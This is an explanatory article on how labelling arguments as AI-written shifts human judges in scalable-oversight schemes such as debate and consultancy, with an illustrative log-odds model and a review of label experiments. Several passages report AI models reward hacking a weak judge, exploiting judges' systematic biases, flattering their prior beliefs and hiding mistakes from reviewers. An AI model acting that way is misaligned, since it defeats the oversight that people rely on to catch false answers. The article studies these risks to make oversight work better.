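# How Labeling an Argument as AI-Generated Affects Human Judges in AI Oversight and Debate

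## Human judges in AI oversight and the authorship label

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. In several of these methods, AI systems write arguments, a human judge reads them and decides which answer is right, and developers use the decision to train or check the AI. Judges often know or can guess that an AI wrote the arguments, which could make them distrust an argument, defer to it or read it more carefully.

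In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people online and showed them pairs of opposing statements about science and technology. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The first statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The second was that the government supported exploratory research and moved on after concluding that supersonic travel was not viable. Each judge picked a statement, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and then read three rounds of debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, each told to stay within 100 words a turn. Debater 1 pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and to the American ban of 1973. Debater 2 described government-funded research programs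 aimed at commercial supersonic flight. Unless they remember Concorde, judges have only the debaters' texts to go on.

The speakers appeared on screen only as "Debater 1" and "Debater 2". If a label above the transcript had identified both as AI systems, the judge might have read the same arguments differently. The judge might have suspected that a chatbot had made up the date of Concorde's first service, or assumed that a system trained on so much text must have the date right.

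### Why the judges are not experts

Developers already train AI systems on human feedback. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that this can continue only if the feedback stays accurate even when the systems pass expert level. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image. Harder tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can recognize when done well. For still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to find. Another AI could point out a flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that criticism either, so the criticism needs its own criticism, and so on.

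*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a potential dependency trap. People want AI most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgment to be confident in the AI there. Hiring better experts only postpones the problem, because once a system knows more than any specialist, even specialists must judge it as laypeople.

Experimenters need questions whose answers they know, so they usually create the gap between judge and AI artificially. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the AI more knowledge than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) did this by asking judges about a science-fiction story that only the AI debaters could read. Carro and colleagues instead chose topics that few laypeople know much about. Neither method fully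 reproduces an AI that reasons better than its judge, and people may well treat an AI that has read the story differently from one that claims to be smarter than they are.

### How debate and consultancy run

In its simplest form, as Irving and colleagues set it out, debate has five parts:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
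4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

In the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Most experiments assign them opposite ones.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a choice of vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali until Alaska's advocate objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bali's advocate replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alaska's advocate cannot answer that, Bali wins. The debaters have not discussed beaches or prices, and have said little about the weather. But if both are strong, their choice to argue about passports is evidence that the other arguments would not have changed the result. This approach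 relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues support this hope with a mathematical analogy, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge and outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With a single AI, the answer to a question q is yes if there is some argument x for which H(q, x) = 1. With an opponent, it is yes only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". They show that, with optimal play and enough turns, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking single answers reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. They leave the human case to experiment. H receives only the question and the statements, while a human judge can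 also take into account who made the statements.

In consultancy, one AI defends one of two answers, chosen by a coin toss. The judge questions the AI for a fixed number of rounds, then accepts or rejects the answer. Since the assigned answer is right half the time, a judge who always accepts the answer scores 50%.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the AI pick the side it argues for. If true answers are easier to argue for, he reasoned, training an AI to be as convincing as possible should push it toward the truth, even if it would otherwise mislead. When Kenton and colleagues ran open consultancy with AI models as judges, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with no hidden source and 71% of questions with images. A credulous judge who accepted every answer would have earned the same scores. One of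 the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments raised this objection in a comment on Roger's post, noting that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy without supervising anything. Assigning sides exposes such deference because it lowers the judge's accuracy, but open consultancy is closer to how people would actually use such a system.

### From verdict to training signal

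In training, the judge's verdict determines the reward. A debater is rewarded for winning, and a consultant's reward can be the probability that the judge gives to its answer. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) describes a theoretical version in which the debaters themselves predict how a person would rule, and a limited number of real rulings is enough to train on computations of any complexity. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. A modest number of human verdicts, including any systematic bias in them, would thus shape a great deal of machine behavior.

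There is now experimental evidence that training can exploit a judge's systematic errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. They sampled the judge's vote eight times for each solution, so a solution with six of the eight votes earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic that attacked it earned 0.25. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, although the team had to cap the length of critiques because the critic had started winning by being verbose. No person judged these debates, so they provide no evidence about labels. They do suggest that if an AI label biases human judges in a predictable way, even slightly, a model may learn to exploit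 that bias during training.

### The label and the text

An authorship label is a statement shown to the reader about who wrote a text. The two main forms are the AI label and the human label, and the usual control is no label. The effect of a label is the difference it makes when the question, the arguments and everything else stay the same.

The label's effect is easy to confuse with the effect of AI writing. An AI's argument may persuade better than a person's because it contains more facts, is clearer or answers objections more patiently, and these qualities would also persuade a reader who didn't know its source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, before answering again.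 In one experiment, participants trusted advisors that were large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. The LLMs and the people wrote different messages, so this comparison cannot separate a preference for machines from the effect of the messages. Another experiment in the paper suggests how much the messages matter. Some participants got only a hint, in which "the LLM Assistant" named the correct answer without giving a reason, while others had a full conversation with an LLM. The conversations persuaded substantially more. The advisor was an LLM in both cases, so a preference for machines cannot explain the difference.

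To isolate the label's effect, an experimenter has to randomly assign labels to the same text. Even then, readers who see no label may make assumptions about who wrote it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that even highly trained judges will assume the model they are given is extremely competent, because otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. If most readers already assume an AI wrote the unlabeled argument, the label gives them little new information, and the experiment may find no difference for that reason alone.

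### What older research on machine advice would predict

Psychologists studied advice from machines well before chatbots existed, and they came away with two findings that point in opposite directions.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and those of a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants later did. Before choosing whether their own estimates or the model's would determine a cash bonus, some saw how far off the model was on each of 15 forecasts, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Across the studies, the model forecast more accurately, but people who had seen how it performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and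 colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people, a tendency now called algorithm appreciation. Jones and colleagues treat this and the opposite finding as holding in different circumstances, with people trusting computers too little in some situations and too much in others. Their own results suggest one way the two findings could fit together. Participants relied heavily on LLM advisors in the early conversations, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of errors.

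Both older papers date from a period when machine advice meant a number or a forecast. Participants in the admissions study had no argument to read, so they could not check the model's reasoning. A debate judge works almost entirely from arguments, and can in principle ignore who wrote them and assess whether the reasoning holds. The older work is therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses about judges than for predicting their verdicts. One hypothesis is aversion, in which judges give an argument less weight because they believe an AI wrote it. The rival hypothesis is deference, also called automation bias, in which judges accept an answer because it comes from an AI and do not check it enough.

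The finding about errors may matter for oversight because, when two AI debaters defend opposite answers, one of them is always wrong. A judge who works through many debates and learns the correct answers will repeatedly see AI systems argue for falsehoods. The forecasting studies can't settle whether that experience would lead judges to distrust AI arguments in general or to develop a useful habit of checking them.

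### An early warning about the judges

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, worried that judges would show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They listed better instructions among the possible remedies, citing evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them toward knowledge and away from belief. Judges also read a label before they reach the arguments, so it might shift their answers in much the same way. Also in 2018, Leike and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

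Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these worries into a research program. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument and will give up a bias once someone exposes it could reach answers far beyond their unaided ability, but one who welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice would reward debaters for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. They admitted that this was only intuition and said that nobody knew on which side of the threshold people fall.

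Irving and Askell's informal trials were a little discouraging. In one, two experts debated whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal, and the lay judge believed the liar. The judge had simply misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers could solve a certain logic problem, they let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. They did not present either trial as real data.

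"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed running debate experiments with human debaters in place of AIs, because language models could not yet hold a debate. The substitution would not be hidden, so judges would know that people had written the arguments. This was a sensible way to study how people reason about arguments. But applying the results to AI debaters also requires assuming that the same judge would rule the same way on the same words if they were labeled as AI-generated, which an all-human experiment cannot test.

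Anyone designing a protocol around human judges has to either make that assumption or check it. Checking it means testing whether an AI label changes verdicts and, if so, whether it makes judges harder or easier to convince. It also means testing whether the label makes verdicts less accurate, since a little suspicion might improve a judge who had been accepting everything.

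## Working out where a label could change a verdict

An AI label can sway a judge without changing the verdict. Even when it changes many verdicts, the judge may still be right just as often. A small model of the judge helps tell these cases apart. The model is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers are made up, and nobody has fitted it to real debates.

The model tracks the judge's belief in log-odds. A judge who thinks the true answer is 75% likely gives it odds of 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1. Zero means 50%. Positive numbers favor the true answer and negative ones the false answer, so +1 is about 73% and −1 about 27%. Recchia and colleagues analyzed their judges' beliefs on this scale, which is convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

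log-odds for the true answer = prior + (strength of the true side's argument − strength of the false side's argument)

The prior is the judge's belief before reading anything. Suppose it is −0.5 in log-odds, which gives the true answer a 38% probability, and suppose the true side argues better by 0.8. The total is then +0.3, which raises the probability to 57%, so the judge picks the true answer. A label could change this total by adding a fixed penalty or bonus, or by leading the judge to discount the evidence or scrutinize it more closely.

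### A fixed penalty or bonus

A judge might take the same amount off every argument with an AI label, however good the argument is. When both debaters carry the label, the penalties cancel and the difference between the two sides stays at 0.8. When only one does, a penalty of 0.4 lowers the true answer to 48% if its advocate carries the label and raises it to 67% if the opponent does. A bonus for AI arguments works the same way with the signs reversed.

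Two text-preference experiments suggest how large such a penalty might be. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) asked crowd workers which of two paragraphs on the same topic, one written by a human and one by an AI, better supported the argument. Workers chose the human-written paragraph 48.9% of the time without labels, 63.7% with correct labels and 31.6% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels reverses their effect, so the size of that effect is half the difference between the last two figures in log-odds, or about 0.67.

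Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The same calculation gives a label effect of about 0.28. In the running example, an effect of that size against the true side would leave the judge almost exactly undecided, and an effect of 0.67 would bring the true answer down to 41%.

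These figures also allow a rough check on whether the penalty is a fixed amount. If it is, the unlabeled result should lie halfway between the other two in log-odds. That predicts 47% for Zhu and colleagues' persuasion task and 55% for the literary task, both close to the actual results. The prediction is less accurate for Zhu and colleagues' news summary task, where people chose the human text 45% of the time rather than the predicted 41%.

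These studies did not test oversight. No pair included a text written to defend a false answer, and one label in the literary study named a celebrated author, whose prestige may have contributed to the effect. The effect sizes are better read as a guide to the size of effect that an experiment on debate should be able to detect.

To measure the effect of a label on one side of a debate, researchers could use the same regression that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used for rhetoric in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their experiment, 369 people each judged one debate between AI systems about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the team gave one side a rhetorical device, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. They predicted the verdict from a variable set to +1 if side A had the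 device, −1 if side B had it and 0 if neither did. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, or roughly 0.35 on the log-odds scale, whichever suspect that side accused. The team had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than for rhetoric in general.

### A discount on the evidence

A judge might instead give AI arguments less weight, for instance because AI systems make things up. Halving all the evidence in the running example shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.4. The total becomes −0.1, so the judge gives the true answer a 48% chance and now picks the false one. The verdict flips even though both debaters carry the same label and the judge treats them alike, because the judge halves the weight of the arguments but not the weight of the prior.

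A discount does harm when the judge's prior is wrong. A judge who started at +0.5 would drop from 79% to 71% and still choose the true answer. This is a problem for debate, which is most useful when it corrects a judge's mistaken first impression. An experiment whose judges mostly start out right will also tend to understate the harm. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, which makes their sample well suited to finding a discount.

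Older psychology research made a distinction like the one between a penalty and a discount. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars from a "blue book" price and an estimate by someone who had inspected the car. The estimators differed in mechanical skill, and some were friends of the buyer or the seller. Skill mostly changed how much weight people gave an estimate. Friendship changed what people took the estimate to mean, as if they had corrected the figure before using it. Birnbaum and Stegner compared the effect of skill to the slope of a line and the effect of friendship to its intercept.

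An AI label could prompt either a discount, by suggesting that the writer is unreliable, or a correction, by suggesting that the writer was built to persuade. In the car experiments, participants corrected more for friendship when the estimator was more skilled. If the same holds for AI, judges who think a system was built to persuade them would correct more for that aim if they thought the system very capable than if they thought it mediocre. Nobody seems to have tested this with debate judges.

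### Closer scrutiny

The label might also make judges read more carefully, which would weaken only arguments with flaws to find. Studies of fallacy detection could test whether it does. If the false side has the worse flaws, careful reading widens the gap between the arguments. Widening the gap from 0.8 to 1.2 raises the true answer from 57% to 67%.

A fixed penalty of 0.4 on the false side also gives 67%, so a rise in accuracy in one arrangement isn't enough to show that judges are reading better. The experimenter also has to test the label on the true side. There, a penalty would lower accuracy to 48%, while scrutiny would do little harm to a sound argument.

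In the detective debates, the 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the judges who spotted the device were more accurate. Liu and colleagues gave the devices to accusers of both culprits and innocent suspects, so a judge who marks down the side using a device will sometimes mark down the side that is right. The comparison is also only a correlation, since a judge who already disbelieved a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

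A true answer can also be argued badly. If the honest debater is the one who made the careless mistake, closer reading will favor the dishonest debater. Scrutiny improves accuracy only to the extent that arguments for false answers have more flaws, and debate itself relies on the hope that they do.

### Why a balanced consultancy experiment can miss the effect

With a single AI adviser there is no opposing argument, and it is simpler to count how often the judge follows the advice. Let p be how often the AI is right and f how often the judge follows it. Assume for now that the judge follows it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. The judge then reaches the correct answer either by following good advice, which happens in a share f·p of cases, or by rejecting bad advice, which happens in a share (1 − f)(1 − p):

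accuracy = f·p + (1 − f)(1 − p)

In standard consultancy the AI is assigned the true answer to defend half the time, so p = 0.5 and accuracy is f/2 + (1 − f)/2, which is 50% for every value of f. Even a label that cut the acceptance rate f from 0.8 to 0.2 would leave accuracy unchanged. An experimenter can therefore detect indiscriminate aversion or deference by recording the acceptance rate, but not by measuring accuracy.

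Carro and colleagues ran balanced consultancy with human judges, whose accuracy was 51.25% before the consultation and 48.75% after. The formula gives this result when judges can't tell good advice from bad, however much they trust advice in general.

When the AI is usually right, however, a drop in f lowers accuracy. At p = 0.75, a fall in f from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces accuracy from 65% to 55%. Each 10-point drop in f lowers accuracy by 10 × (2p − 1) points, so the same aversion reduces accuracy more as the AI improves. As in open consultancy, a judge who accepts everything is as accurate as the AI, here 75%, so a label that encouraged blind acceptance would appear to improve oversight.

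The assumption that f does not depend on correctness is a strong one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how widely accuracy can vary without it. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if the person overrides only good advice, to 100%, if the person overrides only bad advice. The formula above gives 56%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

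The formula can handle this by using two rates instead of one. Suppose the judge follows the AI 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. In balanced consultancy, where the AI is right half the time, accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two rates, or 60%. If a label lowers both rates by 20 points, accuracy is still 60%. But if the AI is right three times out of four, the same label cuts accuracy from 70% to 60%. Balanced consultancy is therefore useful for measuring how well judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't detect a general shift in trust.

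Evidence is mixed on whether judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer in their 2024 experiments, the AI judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not, as the simple formula assumes. The human judges in Recchia and colleagues' study did somewhat better, moving 1.51 in log-odds toward the model's answer when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. A judge who started at even odds would therefore end up 82% confident in a right answer and 69% confident in a wrong one.

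### Which protocols are most exposed

The table ranks four arrangements from most to least exposed. The order is a judgment based on the model and the evidence above, and the middle two places are the least certain.

| Protocol | Fixed penalty or bonus | Discount on AI evidence | What training would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison between a human and an AI answer | Does not cancel | Weakens only the AI answer | Text that readers take for human writing |
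| Debate between an AI and a human | Does not cancel | Weakens only the AI's case | Sounding human, or steering toward points where the judge discounts least |
| One AI adviser | Changes how often the judge accepts | Keeps the judge closer to the prior | Advice that matches what the judge already thinks |
| Debate between two AIs | Cancels | Leaves more weight on the prior | Arguments that flatter the judge's existing beliefs |

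**Preference comparisons** come first because the two answers are often close in quality, so the label can decide which one the judge prefers. Lowering the log-odds by 0.4 takes a judge from 50% to 40%, but takes one who is 95% sure only to 93%.

Removing the label may not be enough, since readers may guess the source anyway. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans* (2025), annotators preferred the human text when they could clearly identify it and otherwise tended to prefer the machine's. Only two or three annotators worked on each language, so this is weak evidence that guesses about the source can affect judgments even in unlabeled comparisons.

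If developers train a model on such comparisons, readers' aversion to AI rewards the model for seeming human. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. The opposite bias would reward whatever readers regard as typical of AI, such as polish and confident formatting. Neither reward depends on the quality of the answer. Using an AI judge wouldn't fix the problem either. Haverals and Martin found that the labels shifted the judgments of 13 AI models about two and a half times as much as they shifted people's, measured in percentage points.

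**Debates between an AI and a human** have the same one-sided penalty, although each side can answer the other. A percentage discount can do more harm here than in a debate between two AIs, because it applies to the AI's whole case and not just to the difference between the cases. If the true side's argument is worth 2.0 and the false side's is worth 1.2, the gap is still 0.8. But if the judge halves only the AI's argument, the true answer's probability falls to 33% when the AI defends it and rises to 71% when the human does.

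Average accuracy can hide these effects. With the fixed penalty of 0.4, the judge's belief in the true answer is 48% when the AI defends it and 67% when the human does. The average is about 57%, the same as without a label. An experimenter who balanced the sides and reported only the overall figure would miss the 19-point gap the label created.

Readers' beliefs about the mixture may matter as much as the mixture itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that presented the same Airbnb host profiles, all written by people, as either human-written or AI-written. Attributing them to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. This result supports putting the two mixed protocols at the top, although trusting a host is very different from judging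 an argument.

**A single AI adviser** avoids the contrast with a human, but if the label makes judges trust the adviser more, there is no rival argument to limit the damage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that some human judges in consultancy sessions sided with a wrong consultant that had offered no plausible evidence. Judges also had trouble interpreting a consultant's silence about contrary evidence, because an honest consultant has none to show and a dishonest one hides it. A label could push judges toward either interpretation.

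AI judges make a similar mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that endorsements of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 configurations examined. If most human judges' errors are also endorsements of wrong answers, a label that increases deference would add to these errors, while one that produces mild aversion might correct them.

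For training, the level of trust matters less than the difference in reward between true and false advice. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring this difference as the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI argues for that. If the judge believes honest advice with probability 0.8 and dishonest advice with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge believes both equally, the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing from honesty, whether the label has raised trust to 90% or lowered it to 30%.

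They also consider a judge who ignores the AI's arguments. The AI then does best by arguing for whatever the judge already believes. Ignoring the arguments is the extreme case of discounting them, and a partial discount pushes the AI in the same direction whenever it can choose its answer. In their small test, with 100 mathematics questions and an AI judge, consultancy did less to favor truth than having the judge ignore the consultant. The danger there was that the consultant would persuade the judge of something false, so discounting an AI's arguments isn't always a mistake.

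**Debates between two AIs** are the least affected by the label, because a judge's general trust or distrust of AI applies equally to both answers. The discount remains, and it halves both the weight of the evidence and the benefit of a better argument. Debaters who can choose their answers would then drift toward ones the judge already favors. Debaters with assigned answers can't switch, but they could learn to present their side as what the judge already believes.

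If a label biases judges in a consistent direction, their errors are systematic. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that a protocol can overcome random errors by asking enough questions, but must find different questions to avoid systematic ones. Trained debaters might instead concentrate their questions where people go wrong. After their 2026 experiments in training by debate, Kenton and colleagues concluded that players exploit the judge by default unless the designers restrict them.

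Closer scrutiny has a similar problem. It rewards arguments without visible flaws, which a model can produce by being right or by hiding its mistakes better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Careful judges would make mistakes harder to hide, but the ones they missed would be difficult to detect.

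### Where the model may fail

The assumption that evidence adds up is probably wrong in detail. Birnbaum and Stegner review earlier research which found that people average sources more than they add them, so each source counts for less when the others are more credible. If debate judges do this, a label that lowers one side's credibility also increases the other side's influence, and a one-sided label would do more harm than the additive model predicts. Equal penalties would still cancel, but only if the judge gave the two debaters equal weight. Judges should come closer to doing that with two copies of the same model than with a strong model and a weak one.

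The model also leaves out the order of speeches. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That effect is larger than the effect of rhetoric. If the human always spoke first in a debate against an AI, a preference for the first speaker would look just like aversion to AI.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes the judge believes the label. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies in online comments, some participants who saw a human label suspected AI because the comments were too polished, and some who saw an AI label inferred a human author from typos or emotional language. Omitting the label isn't necessarily a neutral baseline either, since participants ranked undisclosed authorship last, below AI, when asked which sources they preferred.

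Finally, the model describes one judge, but a panel may include some judges who distrust AI and others who defer to it. Their penalties and bonuses could average to zero even if the label changes individual verdicts in both directions. Asking each judge for a probability before and after the debate shows how much the arguments shifted that judge's view and whether the label changed the size of that shift.

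## Estimating the effect on ratings of an argument

In most experiments on authorship labels, participants read a text, are told that a person or an AI wrote it, and rate its quality, credibility or persuasiveness, but don't give a verdict. These ratings are the most plentiful evidence of how much an AI label counts against a text. Their relevance to a debate judge depends on what the participants rated and what they compared it with.

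### The first experiments

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. They date from the first years after ChatGPT's release, when few readers had much experience of AI writing, but later studies set out to check their result.

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, showed short dialogues to 199 people in the United Kingdom. In one, Robert wonders whether to take a drug called Celunova for his stomach problems. Diane thinks he should and shows him a post, about 100 words long, in which a teacher recovers her health thanks to the drug. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, and the team made up their subjects so that nobody would already have an opinion. What varied was the supposed author: an AI, an AI trained on medical data, an average UK citizen or a medical doctor. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely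 Robert was to take the drug. Similar dialogues dealt with finance and politics, where the human experts were a financial analyst and a political analyst. The average ratings were:

| Supposed author | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.75 | 69.28 | 73.16 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.18 | 62.67 | 66.48 |
| Expert AI | 57.28 | 55.00 | 61.72 |
| AI | 55.82 | 49.76 | 54.55 |

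In health, arguments attributed to a human expert or an average citizen were rated higher than those attributed to either AI, including the one with medical training, and the differences were statistically significant. Arguments attributed to human experts also had significantly higher ratings than those attributed to either AI in finance and politics. In those two fields, the average citizen's lead was significant only over the ordinary AI in finance. With roughly 50 people per label, even a 12-point lead in politics narrowly missed significance.

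Describing the AI as an expert did not significantly change the ratings, although people in a pilot study had rated the expert sources as more reliable. Under the ordinary AI label, a health post that cited statistics scored 73.7 and one that told a story scored 47.9, a larger gap than the one between the citizen and AI labels.

These figures are easy to overread, because participants predicted how a fictional man, Robert, would react to the post, not whether it convinced them. Someone with no objection to AI advice might still give a low rating because they expected Robert to distrust it. The participants' own attitudes toward AI, measured with a 20-item questionnaire, made no significant difference to the effect of the labels. We would expect this if they were thinking about Robert, though the sample was too small to prove it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and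 colleagues' survey of research published up to October 2025, cites the experiment as evidence that AI labels can make an argument less persuasive, but predictions about Robert are not enough to support that claim. An oversight protocol depends on what judges themselves come to think, which these ratings don't measure.

Palmer and Spirling (2024) came closer to a judge's task. They collected arguments for and against positions in American politics from crowd workers and from a language model, then asked other crowd workers which of two competing arguments was stronger. Judges who didn't know who wrote the arguments found the model's at least as convincing as the human ones, but judges who did know preferred the human arguments. This resembles a debate between an AI and a human, where a penalty for being an AI applies to only one side and so doesn't cancel out. But the judges assessed the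 strength of arguments about contested policies, so none of them could be right or wrong about the answer.

### Favoritism toward humans or aversion to AI

Zhang and Gosline (2023) found a similar pattern in advertising. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, and disclosing the source reduced the gap. Zhang and Gosline attributed the reduction to people giving human work extra credit rather than marking down AI work.

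An experiment with only a human label and an AI label can't distinguish aversion to AI from favoritism toward humans. If the same text scores 70 with the human label and 60 with the AI label, the human label may have added ten points or the AI label may have subtracted ten. A score near 70 without a label would suggest aversion, and a score near 60 would suggest favoritism. Teigen and colleagues had no unlabeled group, and they acknowledge that they would have needed one to establish a bias against AI. Even an unlabeled group isn't enough when judges choose between a human text and an AI text, as Palmer and Spirling's did, because the choice shows only which text they prefer, not whether they rated one higher or the other lower because of its label.

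Unlabeled readers also make guesses about the author, and this complicates the test. Suppose they think there is a probability q that a person wrote the text, and their rating is the corresponding mixture of the two labeled scores:

unlabeled score = q × 70 + (1 − q) × 60

Suppose readers rate a text 70 when it is labeled as written by a person and 60 when it is labeled as written by an AI. Without a label, readers who are 90% sure that a person wrote it would rate it 69. The AI label would lower their rating by 9 points and the human label would raise it by only 1, so they appear averse to AI. Readers who are 90% sure that an AI wrote it would rate it 61 without a label, so the effects are reversed and they appear to favor humans. Both groups feel the same way about human and AI authors and differ only in their guess about who wrote the text. An experimenter therefore has to ask the unlabeled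 readers who they think wrote it.

If debate judges already assume that an AI wrote what they are reading, q is close to zero, so an AI label should change their ratings little. Telling them that a person wrote one of the arguments could change their ratings much more.

### Newer experiments on advice and health messages

Two newer experiments did include an unlabeled group. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. They assigned the labels regardless of who had written the advice. In their first experiment, each participant read five texts that were all labeled human, all labeled AI or all unlabeled. The main question was whether they would be satisfied to receive the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

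Average scores across the human and AI texts were 3.89 with the human label, 3.84 with no label and 3.72 with the AI label. About three-quarters of the gap between the two labels lies between no label and the AI label. This could reflect aversion to AI, but the calculation above predicts the same pattern if unlabeled readers assumed a human author. They probably did, because Festor and colleagues had deliberately chosen the texts that earlier readers were most confident a human had written.

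The label's effect in this experiment was also not significant at the team's strict 1% threshold. Many participants may not have noticed the label, since 288 of the 931 couldn't recall what the instructions had told them about authorship. Removing them left 268 people in the AI group and 155 in the unlabeled group. If forgetful people were more likely to pass this recall check in one group than in another, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

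In the second experiment, the team dropped the unlabeled group and repeated the label on every page, next to an icon of a person or a robot. Among the 500 participants who remained after similar checks, the human label raised quality ratings by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are) over the AI label. The real author had about twice as large an effect, with GPT-4's advice scoring 0.53 standard deviations higher than the human advice.

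In the first experiment, accurate labels reduced GPT-4's lead over human advice from 0.48 points without labels to 0.27, but didn't reverse it. GPT-4's advice scored 3.91 with an AI label, and human advice scored 3.64 with a human label. In Zhu and colleagues' paired comparison, by contrast, the texts were so evenly matched that the labels determined which one most readers chose.

Some of the penalty on advice may be specific to advice. In the second experiment, the AI label significantly lowered ratings of emotional empathy (how far the author seemed to share the friend's feelings). Its effect on ratings of cognitive empathy (how well the author seemed to recognize those feelings) was too small to be significant. Readers may doubt that an AI can share heartbreak without doubting that it understands the problem. That doubt may matter less in a debate about supersonic aircraft, where the debater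 doesn't need to share anyone's feelings.

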